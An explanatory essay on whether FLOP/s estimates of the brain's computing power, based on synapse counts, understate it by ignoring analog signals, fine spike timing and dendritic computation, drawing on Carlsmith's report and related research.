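# The analog-computation objection to FLOP-based estimates of brain compute

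## How synapse counts become a FLOP/s figure, and what the objection says

The analog-computation objection is an argument about how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. Researchers have published estimates for decades, and some use them to forecast when AI systems might do what people can do. The usual method multiplies the number of signals that arrive each second at the connections between brain cells by the few arithmetic operations a computer needs to represent each signal. Critics reply that this may leave out most of what brain cells do. Voltages in the cells vary continuously and can be very finely timed, and much processing may happen inside the cells' branches. The brain's physics does all this with few resources, while a digital computer would have to calculate it step by step. If the critics are right, the usual estimates are too low, perhaps by many factors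 of ten, and forecasts based on them are too early.

These estimates use the FLOP as their unit. A FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two floating-point numbers (a computer's version of scientific notation), and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. The V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs up to about 1e14 FLOP/s (1e14 is a 1 followed by 14 zeros). Real machines also need enough memory and fast enough connections, which the estimates do not include.

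The human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive signals, and a long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane maintain a voltage across it. When this voltage crosses a threshold, protein gates called ion channels open and the neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, a spike, down its axon. The axon ends in synapses, the junctions with other neurons. A spike arriving there can release chemicals that cross a thin gap and push the receiving neuron's voltage up or down. The expected size of this push, called the synaptic weight, changes with experience.

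The usual estimate counts spikes, which are close to all-or-nothing. The voltage that leads up to a spike is analog, meaning it varies continuously instead of taking a fixed set of values.

### The count

The most detailed treatment is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts. He used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, to perform any cognitive task the brain can. The mechanistic method estimates the compute needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. The functional method starts with the compute that artificial systems need to approximate the work of one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales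 up to the whole brain. The limit method combines the brain's energy budget with the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit of information. The communication method draws on how much information the brain can move per second.

The synapse-count estimate belongs to the mechanistic method. It multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOPs per spike

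| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e14 | 1e15 |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOPs per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 1e13 | 1e17 |

Neurons fire less often than many earlier authors assumed. They can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates used a rate near that. But recordings in living animals mostly show 0.01 to 10 spikes a second, and electrodes tend to pick out the busier cells. Carlsmith relies most on evidence about energy use. By one 2003 calculation, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

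The low figure for FLOPs per spike counts a single addition, of the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high figure, 100, allows for more complicated processing. It exceeds the 40 FLOPs that Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who designs low-power circuits modelled on biology, assigns to the rise and decay of a synapse's response after a spike. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020* (2020), Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, accepts the same range, with a best guess of 10 to 100. The effect of a spike might depend on recent activity at the synapse, on ion concentrations, or on which other chemicals are present. He would find thousands of FLOPs per spike very strange, because a synapse has room for only a limited number of mechanisms and each is somewhat random.

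Carlsmith allows another 100 to 1 million FLOP/s per neuron for computing when it fires, which over 1e11 neurons again comes to 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. The top of that range is enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the ion currents across a neuron's membrane. He thinks learning fits in the same range and that the brain's other signalling, for instance through non-neuronal cells, adds little. He admits that the ranges match partly because of his method, since he started from one FLOP per spike and then looked at how much an extra two orders of magnitude would cover.

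Similar estimates from other authors add little support, because nearly all of them use the same method. Published estimates based on synapse counts run from about 1e12 to 1e17 in various units, and Carlsmith traces the spread mainly to different synapse numbers and firing rates. The objection challenges the method itself. If counting spikes is the wrong way to measure what a brain does, all of these estimates are wrong.

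### Two strengths of the objection

In its strong form, the objection is that a digital machine cannot reproduce continuous processes at all, so no number of FLOP/s would be enough. Carlsmith assumes the opposite without arguing for it. He calls the assumption widely shared and lists a few dissenters, such as Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose, whose doubts about machine intelligence have mostly had other grounds. A digital simulation can approximate a continuous quantity as finely as anyone likes. A defender of the strong form therefore has to hold that thinking depends on differences in voltage or timing too small for any finite approximation, even though the brain's own noise blurs small differences. If the strong form were correct, no FLOP/s estimate would be valid, so it cannot be a reason for a higher one.

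The moderate form of the objection, which is the one that matters for the estimates, holds that a computer can reproduce what the brain does, but only with orders of magnitude more computation than the synapse count suggests. Carlsmith lists this among the reasons his own range might be too low, since the brain may rely on analog physics, very fine timing or biochemistry that is "cheap for the brain, but very expensive to simulate."

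Some of the best statements of this view come from the interviews behind his report, which Open Philanthropy published as summaries, not transcripts. In *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019* (Open Philanthropy, 2019), Cao, a philosopher at Stanford's neurosciences institute, contrasts the brain with engineered computers. All that matters about a transistor is whether its voltage is above or below a threshold, and designers work hard to keep everything else happening in the material from affecting that. On Cao's account, the brain's workings are not shielded from its chemistry in this way, and the brain exploits that chemistry to compute efficiently. Protein interactions are "free" for the brain because they happen anyway, but a simulation has to compute every one. As a caution, Cao cites the bacterium *E. coli*, a single cell whose behaviour had resisted computational modelling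 despite a great deal of effort and computing power.

Eve Marder, a neuroscientist at Brandeis University, bases her version of the objection on a circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives. Simple models reproduce the circuit's rhythms well enough, but she argues in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020* (2020) that they lose the smooth transitions between modes of operation. If a three-channel model replaces a neuron that has eight kinds of ion channel, its behaviour will jump abruptly where the real cell's changes gradually. An animal needs smooth transitions to go from a walk to a run without falling over. Marder also distrusts the habit of modelling fast processes and treating slow ones as fixed. Researchers adopted it partly because they lacked the computing power to model both, but in the animal, processes that take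 milliseconds and processes that take hours keep altering each other.

Marder gave no figure for how much compute this would add, and she does not think about neurons in terms of computational power. Going from three channels to eight should multiply the FLOP/s by a small number, not by thousands. The increase could be larger if, as Carlsmith notes is possible, a faithful model had to update its many slow variables as often as its fastest ones. Marder's more damaging point is that nobody can tell whether a simplification has left out something essential without knowing what the circuit is for, which is unknown for most of the brain.

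Stephen Larson co-founded OpenWorm, a project to simulate the nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020* (2020), he reports that no model had yet captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does. A very simple network can make a simulated worm crawl forwards, but making it crawl backwards requires retraining the network, and even then it is unclear whether the simulated worm reverses for the same reasons a real worm does. Larson doubts that the simplest neuron models will be enough. *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power* (Halilovic, 2026) suggests that this doubt persists.

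In their 2008 study of brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the compute required at the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop found most plausible. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, their estimates were 1e18, 1e22 and 1e25 FLOP/s. The highest is a hundred million times the top of Carlsmith's range.

### Rival defaults

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Anthony Zador, September 12, 2019* (2019), Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory compares modeling the brain to building a car with an existing car as the template. The builder needs an engine and wheels but can ignore the thread count on the bolts, which matters only to someone repairing the original. Zador thinks something like an integrate-and-fire model is enough. In such a model, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold.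 In his view, the timing of the spikes matters, but the details of how a cell generates them do not. He roughly estimates the cortex's compute as 1e10 neurons times 1,000 connections times one spike a second, or 1e13 FLOP/s.

The best evidence on this side comes from Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology, who studies the retina. Experimenters can control the retina's input, record its output and know broadly what it does. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), he reports that point neuron models, which ignore a neuron's branches and sum all its inputs in one place, have predicted the retina's output well. Current retinal models account for about 80 percent of the variation in its responses to natural scenes. Meister grants that protein circuits elsewhere in the brain could be doing elaborate chemical computation,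 but he adds complexity only when the evidence requires it.

Larson, by contrast, told Open Philanthropy that while it remains unclear how much biological detail a model can safely leave out, the default should be to assume the worst case, and anyone who wants to simplify has the burden of proof. He is not persuaded by results from the retina, because other tissue has different cell types and functions. Simple models may also look good because researchers talk about the cases where those models worked.

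Much of the disagreement comes from these starting points, because both sides know the same facts but interpret them differently. Marblestone, who places himself between the camps, finds Marder's crab circuit reassuring. He told Open Philanthropy that in any one of the circuit's states, the fast computation is fairly easy to understand, and the complicated molecular machinery serves to keep the circuit robust. The worm doesn't worry him either, because researchers' difficulty is in finding the right parameters for its neurons, not in having enough computing power to run them. That seems the better explanation of OpenWorm's difficulties, since Larson himself attributes them partly to how recently it became possible to measure the worm's nervous system properly. The failure to simulate the worm's 302 neurons is therefore only weak evidence that simulating them takes many FLOP/s, though it is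 good evidence that researchers don't yet know enough about them.

Neither default is a safe basis for an estimate. Carlsmith observes that so little is known that anyone who starts with a firm view of the brain's complexity and demands proof to the contrary will not get it. A worst-case rule also has no natural stopping point. Sandberg and Bostrom's table continues down to the random behaviour of single molecules, at 1e43 FLOP/s, so somebody must choose a level of detail before the rule yields a number. The simple default is weak too, as Zador acknowledged that his views rest largely on gut feeling and scientific taste. Carlsmith separates how neuroscientists should do their work from how one should bet today on what they will find. Larson's caution is good advice for modellers but less useful as a bet, and he does not really offer it as one, since he concludes that the evidence supports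 no FLOP/s figure, high or low. A forecaster who has to use some figure must therefore spread probability over both possibilities.

### Simulating versus matching

The moderate objection is also complicated by the difference between simulating the brain, which means reproducing its physical activity, and matching it, which means only performing the same tasks equally well. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a computer chip, the V100. Investigators who didn't know how the chip works might estimate its power by the mechanistic method, counting its 2e10 transistors and allowing one FLOP per transistor for each of its roughly 1e9 clock ticks a second. That gives 2e19 FLOP/s, but the chip actually delivers about 1e14, so the estimate is too high by a factor of 200,000. Programmers found a similar gap when they simulated the 6502, an early microprocessor, transistor by transistor. Carlsmith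 estimates that the simulation ran about a million times less efficiently than the chip.

The amount of compute needed to simulate a process is, by itself, weak evidence of how much useful computation the process performs. Predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but that doesn't make the hurricane usable as one. The same reply applies to Cao's "free" biochemistry, and Cao partly concedes it. Cao told Open Philanthropy that a model containing only the dynamics relevant to some set of cognitive tasks might not take much compute to run, though it is hard to have intuitions either way without a principled way to pick out those dynamics.

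The V100 example does not settle the question in favor of low estimates, however, because engineers designed the chip to have a level of description at which almost all of its physics can be ignored. Cao contends that the brain was not built that way. If so, ignoring its lower levels could reduce the compute required by a factor far smaller than 200,000. Carlsmith also warns of the opposite error, that a model at the wrong level might need little compute but fail to do the tasks. Finding the right level from the outside is hard even when one exists. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscientific methods to a simulated 6502 microprocessor. Although they could inspect every transistor, the methods found interesting patterns without revealing how the chip processes information.

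## Continuous signals and fine timing: what they cost to reproduce digitally

Where two wires join, the current leaving the junction equals the sum of the currents entering it. An analog circuit can therefore add two numbers with a piece of wire, while a digital circuit has to store each number as ones and zeros and add them with many logic gates. Rahul Sarpeshkar based his engineering case for analog computation on examples like this. *Analog Versus Digital* (Sarpeshkar, 1998) argues that the most efficient computer would mix analog and digital methods and spread its information over many wires, and that the brain is probably so efficient because it works this way. *Analog synthetic biology* (Sarpeshkar, 2014) adds chemical counterparts. Two genes that make the same protein add their outputs, two molecules that bind to each other perform a multiplication, and the steady breakdown of a molecule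 smooths a signal over time.

The analog advantage holds only at low precision. An analog signal carries all its information in one value, so each extra bit of precision requires distinguishing twice as many levels despite noise. In the analog memory arrays described in *Energy Scaling Advantages of Resistive Memory Crossbar Based Computation*, the energy needed to overcome noise grows with the square of the number of levels, so each extra bit quadruples it. A digital circuit needs only a few more gates for each extra bit.

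Sarpeshkar calculates the precision at which digital addition becomes more efficient than analog addition inside a yeast cell. The analog adder needs two genes at any precision, whereas an 8-bit digital adder needs 129 logic components, each with its own protein. The analog version uses fewer molecules up to about 8 bits and less power up to about 10. At that upper limit, a single addition would consume almost all of the cell's energy supply. If the digital components could work with a tenth as many molecules, the analog version would use less power only up to about 7 bits. Sarpeshkar thinks cells probably compute with many interacting analog units of only 2 to 5 bits each.

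Analog hardware's savings in parts and energy don't translate directly into FLOP/s. The digital adder may need 129 components where the analog one needs two, but a computer reproducing either performs one addition, which is one FLOP. Energy and part counts measure the brain's efficiency as hardware, while the FLOP/s figure depends on how many quantities a computer must track, how often it must update them and how many operations each update takes. Sarpeshkar's own estimate for the brain, which Carlsmith cites from a 2010 book, multiplies 240 trillion synapses by 5 spikes a second and about 50 FLOPs per spike to get 6e16 FLOP/s. Sarpeshkar offers this as a lower bound, so it doesn't rule out much higher numbers, but it lies within Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 and includes no extra multiplier for the efficiency of analog hardware.

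### Noise and precision

Noise makes most of a voltage's possible values indistinguishable from one another. Carlsmith collects several estimates of how many values can still be told apart. The neuroscientist Christof Koch doubted that any variable in a neuron, such as its membrane voltage, has a range more than about 100 times its noise, which amounts to 6 or 7 bits. Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a synapse's strength holds at least 4.7 bits, or about 26 distinguishable levels. Other estimates for synapses range from less than one bit to 5 bits. A standard FLOP works on 32-bit numbers, but Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough.

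The noise estimates support Sarpeshkar's view of the brain but also weaken the objection. According to *Low-Power Analog Processing for Sensing Applications*, analog circuits have their clearest energy advantage at signal-to-noise ratios below about 40 decibels, which is a voltage ratio of 100 to 1, the same as Koch's limit. So the brain's signals seem to fall in the range where analog hardware saves the most energy, but signals that coarse are also easy to store as short digital numbers.

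Noise might contribute to the brain's computation, in which case a simulation would have to include it. When a spike arrives at a synapse, for example, each packet of neurotransmitter is released only with some probability. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, thinks this randomness would take little energy to imitate. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, he estimates that randomly sampling the release at a synapse with 10 packets, at 8 bits of precision, would take about as much energy as one FLOP. Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, thought it was an open question whether the brain controls this randomness in more complicated ways.

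A mathematical result also bears on the strong form of the objection, that no digital machine can match a continuous one. Maass and Orponen (1996), in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, consider a machine whose state is a point in a bounded continuous space. At each step the machine moves to a new state, which noise then shifts at random. It must answer yes-or-no questions about its input correctly with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin. They prove that, under mild conditions on the noise, a finite automaton (a digital machine with a fixed number of states) can answer the same questions. This holds however small the noise is, even if the analog machine has unlimited time and its settings are arbitrary real numbers. Without noise, such machines can do more than any finite automaton, but noise, roughly speaking, blurs neighbouring states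 together, so that only finitely many differ enough to lead reliably to different answers.

The theorem covers networks of noisy spiking neurons, including those that encode information in exact spike times. It assumes that time advances in discrete steps, but a step can be a window of, say, 30 milliseconds within which spikes can occur at any time. The strong form of the objection is wrong for any system the theorem covers.

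The moderate form of the objection still stands, because the theorem does not show that the digital machine would need little compute. Maass and Orponen's bound on the machine's number of states depends partly on the dimension of the state space, which would be enormous for a brain. The theorem does not specify how many operations per second the machine would need. Noise limits the precision of each quantity, but not the number of quantities or how often a computer must update them.

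### The cost of fine timing

How often a simulation updates can change the estimate more than its precision does. The synapse-count estimate assumes that a synapse needs no FLOPs while no spike is arriving, which is nearly all the time. Many brain simulations instead update everything at fixed time steps. Carlsmith notes that using 1-millisecond steps at synapses would put the starting figure at 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update.

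Some neurons have far more precise timing than that. An owl locates sounds partly by the difference in when they reach its two ears, and neurons in its auditory system respond to changes of less than 10 microseconds in this difference, although each spike lasts about a millisecond. If every synapse in the human brain needed updating every 10 microseconds, the total would rise another hundredfold.

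| When the simulation updates a synapse | Updates per synapse per second | FLOP/s at one FLOP per update |
|---|---|---|
| When a spike arrives | 0.1 to 1 | 1e13 to 1e15 |
| Every millisecond | 1,000 | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| Every 10 microseconds | 100,000 | 1e19 to 1e20 |

However, a simulation can reproduce fine timing without fine time steps. An event-driven simulation stores the time of each spike as a number and updates a neuron only when a spike reaches it. It first calculates how far the neuron's voltage has decayed since the last input. In a simple model neuron, a voltage V decays to V·e^(−t/τ) after t milliseconds, where the constant τ sets the speed of decay, so one calculation covers the whole interval. The simulation then adds the synaptic weight and checks whether the voltage has reached the neuron's threshold. These steps take a handful of FLOPs per arriving spike.

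Greater precision then needs longer numbers, not more calculations. In the Open Philanthropy notes, Christiano estimates that if a neuron fires about once a second, recording a spike to the nearest millisecond takes about 10 bits and to the nearest microsecond about 20, so a thousandfold gain in precision adds only about 10 bits. He also suggests that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over a period and then compute all its spikes for that period at once. The brain is full of loops, so a neuron's output can affect its own input, but only after the spike has had time to travel, and the program can safely wait at least that long.

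Programmers can also mix the two approaches. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, whose 2009 simulator Carlsmith describes, updated neurons at every time step but synapses only when spikes arrived. This saves a lot of computation because there are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses. Eugene Izhikevich's neuron model, for example, takes 13 FLOPs per step. Using it to update all 1e11 neurons in the brain every 10 microseconds would take about 1e17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, instead of 1e19 to 1e20. Even so, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 1e18 FLOP/s.

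### Where the saving fails

Event-driven simulation works when nothing important happens between spikes, or when a formula can calculate what does. Neither condition holds for gap junctions, which are channels that connect two neurons directly. They let voltage changes too small to cause a spike pass in both directions within a fraction of a millisecond. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large simulations of the brain, told Open Philanthropy that a model can treat a gap junction as a connection that updates at every time step. With 1-millisecond steps, one gap junction would then need as many updates as a thousand ordinary synapses that each receive one spike a second.

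Textbooks describe gap junctions as much rarer than ordinary synapses, but that does not establish that they are a thousand times rarer. If, for illustration, there were one for every hundred synapses, they would add 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s at 1-millisecond steps and 1e17 to 1e18 at 10-microsecond steps. Each update probably takes few FLOPs. Barak Pearlmutter, another of Carlsmith's interviewees, expected gap junctions to be easy to model because they behave almost linearly and without delay. Stephen Larson of OpenWorm was less sure, because they might help produce nearly chaotic network activity. Carlsmith's best guess is that they add little, but he bases this mainly on how little importance neuroscientists seem to give them.

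Graded release causes a similar problem. The eye's light-sensitive cells do not spike, and release neurotransmitter continuously in amounts that follow their voltage. Some other neurons in early sensory systems and in invertebrates do the same, so a simulation has to keep updating the voltage of all these cells. Elsewhere in the brain, a neuron's voltage just before a spike can change how much neurotransmitter the spike releases. This is easier to simulate, because the program can attach one more number to the spike. In most of the studies Carlsmith found, the effect also required the voltage to stay raised for between 100 milliseconds and several seconds, which suggests that it is slow and needs few updates.

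Learning may be the exception that requires more compute. If a synapse contains chemical processes that keep changing between spikes, and no formula predicts their state when the next spike arrives, the program has to update every synapse at every step. It then needs 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s again for each FLOP in an update. Detailed models of a neuron's ion channels or dendrites can also require continuous tracking, but their compute grows with the number of neurons and branches.

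### Spike rates or spike times

Neuroscientists disagree about how much of this timing the brain uses. Many describe a neuron by its rate, the average number of spikes over some period, while others hold that the time of each spike matters. One argument for rates is that a neuron responds differently to each repetition of the same stimulus. Another comes from a simulation by Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman, in which changing a single spike among millions completely reorganised the network's firing within half a second. The brain keeps working even though noise constantly shifts its spikes, so it presumably doesn't depend on their exact pattern.

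The neuroscientist Romain Brette replied in 2015 that a neuron's response can vary without being random, because the neuron may be in a different state each time or be receiving other inputs that the experimenter doesn't control. Direct evidence of precise timing also exists in the owl's hearing and the salamander's retina. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many contexts but not all, which seems reasonable. He adds that precise cases may be rare, or may come from combining many less precise inputs. Even in the owl, the neurons that detect microsecond differences signal them by changing their firing rates.

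The dispute over whether firing rates are enough or spike times matter affects the FLOP/s figure less than it might seem. If rates are enough, a model can use longer time steps and perhaps fewer operations than the synapse count allows. If spike times matter, an event-driven program can preserve them with about as many operations as the synapse count allows. Precise timing adds many operations only when the program must also track something between spikes.

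### The energy ceiling

Carlsmith's limit method is meant to put an upper bound on the brain's computation, whatever mechanism the brain uses. Erasing a bit merges two possible states of a memory into one, and by Landauer's principle this must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, this minimum is about 3e-21 joules. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7e21 bits per second.

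Anders Sandberg's 2016 calculation, which Carlsmith quotes, uses a minimum heat of 1.3e-21 joules and so gives a limit of 1.6e22 from the same 20 watts. The difference probably arose because the calculation used the base-10 logarithm of 2, which gives that minimum heat, where the formula calls for the natural logarithm.

However, erasures and FLOPs are different things, and a computer can in principle calculate without erasing anything. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, and clears its intermediate results by undoing the steps that produced them. Christiano told Open Philanthropy that this takes only modest extra computation, though the hardware is very hard to build. He therefore thinks that Landauer's principle alone sets no upper limit on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. For example, the principle would not rule out proteins that somehow multiplied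 large matrices reversibly.

An analog system can take a great deal of compute to simulate while erasing few bits. A glass of water at a constant temperature erases nothing, but no computer could follow all its molecules. The neuroscientist Henry Markram has estimated that a molecular simulation of the human brain in real time would take about 4e29 FLOP/s, which is some 60 million FLOPs for every bit that the brain has the energy to erase. So the ceiling cannot limit the compute needed to simulate the brain, and it can limit the compute needed to match the brain only if the brain cannot use most of that molecular activity.

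Christiano gives a reason to think the brain can't compute reversibly. An ordinary computer uses energy to force its parts into known states before each step. A reversible computer can't do this, so its calculation has to come out right whatever state every relevant particle is in. Christiano calls this a very difficult engineering challenge, and thinks a brain that had solved it would be qualitatively more impressive than any other known biological machinery. He would be surprised if the brain got more useful computation out of one molecule of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, than engineers get out of a FLOP. Carlsmith estimates that the brain uses at most about 1e20 ATP molecules per second, so Christiano is very confident that 1e20 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. He would also bet that the brain uses at least 10 ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which would lower the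 figure to 1e19 FLOP/s.

This is a judgement about what evolution could build, not a law of physics, and the evidence from biology is mixed. A 2017 paper by Kempes and colleagues found that cells use only about ten times the Landauer minimum energy to assemble proteins. Signalling in the nervous system is much less efficient. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 100,000 to 100 million times the thermodynamic minimum. Carlsmith does not consider the energy argument conclusive either, but he thinks the brain's work is unlikely to require more FLOP/s than the ceiling.

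Christiano's version also bears on the highest figure for fine timing. Updating 1e15 synapses every 10 microseconds means 1e20 updates a second, so the brain has at most one ATP molecule for each. Christiano thinks the brain needs ten times that to do anything as useful as a FLOP. If he is right, most updates in such a simulation would reproduce activity that the brain doesn't use.

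## Dendrites: how much computation one neuron performs

The top of Carlsmith's range allows 1 million FLOP/s per neuron for computing when it fires, enough for a detailed point neuron model. Such a model treats the dendrites, where most of a cortical neuron's synapses are, as plain wires. If the dendrites process their inputs on the way to the cell body, determining when the neuron fires could take much more computation.

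Dendrites do more than carry signals. Their electrical resistance, capacitance and shape make inputs interact, so the effect of two inputs together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Many dendrites also contain ion channels that can set off a spike within a single branch. Spikes from the cell body can travel back up the tree, and if one coincides with certain inputs there, the cell may fire a burst. NMDA receptors, which are channels at the synapses, are also nonlinear. They open fully only when neurotransmitter is present and the local voltage is already raised. One input has little effect on them, but several arriving together on a branch raise the voltage, which opens more receptors and raises it further. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* describes the spike that leaves the cell as only the final step in a series of nonlinear operations.

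Recordings from living animals suggest that dendritic spikes are common. Moore and colleagues found in 2017 that dendrites spiked five times as often as cell bodies during slow-wave sleep and ten times as often during exploration. They suggested that dendritic spikes might dominate the brain's energy use, and Carlsmith reasons that the brain is unlikely to use so much energy on something useless. Even so, dendritic spikes would add little to a count of events. A neuron with 50 branches, each spiking 10 times a second, would produce 500 dendritic spikes a second, while its synapses might receive 1,000 to 10,000 spikes in the same time. But working out when the dendritic spikes occur could take a lot of computation.

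Some of this activity may make a neuron simpler to model. Chris Eliasmith told Open Philanthropy of arguments that active dendrites boost signals from distant synapses, which would otherwise fade. On this view, the boost brings the cell closer to simply adding its inputs. In locusts, a neuron that helps the insect avoid collisions appears to use its dendrites and cell body to compute logarithms, multiplications and additions. A program that only has to reproduce the neuron's output could do this arithmetic directly.

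### A deep network in place of one cell

The strongest evidence for a high figure comes from a study by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, released as a preprint in 2019 and published in *Neuron* in 2021. They started with a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, the main excitatory type of neuron in the cortex, from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. They fed random spikes into the model's 1,278 input channels and recorded the voltage at its cell body and the spikes it produced. Then they trained artificial neural networks to predict that output, millisecond by millisecond, from the input alone.

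Accurate prediction required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. It explained 94.6 percent of the variation in voltage. Its AUC for spikes was 0.991, meaning it had a 99.1 percent chance of giving a higher spike probability to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random one without. When the researchers removed the NMDA currents from the cell model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) reports that the published paper gives a range of five to eight layers for the full cell.

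Carlsmith calculated how much compute the seven-layer network would need. Each channel takes input from 35 time points in the layer below. The first layer therefore needs 1,278 × 35 × 128, or 5.7 million, multiply-adds per millisecond of activity, and the other six need 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or 3.4 million. The total rounds up to 1e7 multiply-adds per millisecond. Each multiply-add counts as two FLOPs, so one cell needs 2e10 FLOP/s and 1e11 cells need 2e21 FLOP/s. This is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

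Multiplying by every neuron in the brain overstates the total, because about four-fifths of them are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny granule cells with only a few short dendrites. The cortex has about 1.6e10 neurons. If each needed a seven-layer network, the total would be 3e20 FLOP/s, which is still 3,000 times the top of the range. It is also well above the limit of roughly 2e19 FLOP/s that Carlsmith derives from the brain's energy supply and Paul Christiano's view that the brain needs at least 10 ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP.

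A simple neuron model did much worse on this test. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) fitted a basic integrate-and-fire neuron to the same data, and it scored only 0.912. It put the wrong millisecond first in about 9 percent of pairs, compared with 0.9 percent for the deep network. Simple models did better in an earlier, less demanding comparison. In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues predicted the output of a detailed pyramidal cell model in much less temporal detail. A two-layer network explained 94 percent of the variance, and a one-layer network explained 82 percent. So part of the jump from two layers to seven probably comes from requiring millisecond precision, which much of the brain may not need.

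### Smaller replacements

Beniaguev and his co-authors pointed out that a network that reproduces a neuron's behavior gives only an upper bound on the compute required. They published their data so that others could look for a smaller model, and Spieler and colleagues found one.

Their Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron keeps a fading trace of recent spikes at each synapse. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer uses these traces and the contents of about 20 memory units to update those units. Each unit decays at its own rate, learned in training. The seven-layer network has no such memory, so it must process a stretch of past input each time. A variant, the Branch-ELM, adds up the traces from neighbouring synapses, as a dendritic branch might, and passes only the sums to the small network.

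The seven-layer network has about 10 million adjustable parameters. The ELM neuron reaches the same accuracy with 53,000, and the Branch-ELM with 8,100. The figures per second and for larger numbers of cells are calculated from the FLOPs that Spieler and colleagues report for each half-second sample.

| Model of the rat cell | Spike accuracy (AUC) | FLOP/s per cell | 1.6e10 cortical cells | 1e11 cells |
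|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | 0.991 | 2e10 | 3e20 | 2e21 |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | 0.991 | 5e8 | 9e18 | 5e19 |
| ELM neuron | 0.992 | 1e8 | 2e18 | 1e19 |
| Branch-ELM neuron | 0.992 | 4e7 | 6e17 | 4e18 |

In about four years, the estimate for the same cell at the same accuracy fell by a factor of more than 500. Some of the remaining computation also looks avoidable. About 10 million of the Branch-ELM's 18 million FLOPs per sample don't depend on the number of memory units, so they presumably update the trace at every synapse each millisecond. If all the traces on a branch fade at the same rate, a program could track one fading sum per branch instead. Without those 10 million FLOPs, the estimate for the cortex would be about 3e17.

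That is still above Carlsmith's range, though no longer far above it. A Branch-ELM neuron takes almost 40 times the range's maximum of 1 million FLOP/s for a firing decision. Larger versions hardly improve the fit, since going from 20 memory units to 50 raises the AUC only from 0.9924 to 0.9925. Cutting the model down to one memory unit and simple addition lowers it to 0.926. Reproducing the cell model's behaviour thus seems to need only a moderate amount of nonlinear processing, at least for the inputs in this data set.

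### The limit that a branching tree imposes

Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, suggested that dendrites could add only a limited amount of computation. In his view, many forms of dendritic computation consist of adding up some of a neuron's inputs and applying a nonlinear function to the sum. Because the branches form a tree, there cannot be more of these sums than inputs.

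Carlsmith illustrates the argument with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. A point neuron model needs 1,000 FLOPs to sum the inputs and, on a generous estimate, 10 for the nonlinear function that produces its output, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are divided among 10 dendritic subunits, each sums 100 inputs and applies its own nonlinear function, which takes 1,100 FLOPs across all 10 subunits. The cell body then sums the 10 results and applies a final function, which takes another 20 FLOPs and brings the total to 1,120, only 11 percent more than the point neuron model needs. Each subunit adds 11 FLOPs, so even the maximum of 1,000 subunits would add 11,000, about 11 times the original total.

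However, this ceiling holds only if the point neuron model also processes every input at every time step, whereas the synapse-count estimate counts operations only when spikes arrive. If each of the 1,000 synapses receives one spike per second, at one FLOP per spike, processing the neuron's inputs takes 1,000 FLOP/s. If the neuron has 100 subunits and a program recalculates each one every millisecond, at 11 FLOPs per calculation, the subunits take 1.1 million FLOP/s, which is 1,100 times as many. Even 10 subunits would take 110 times as many.

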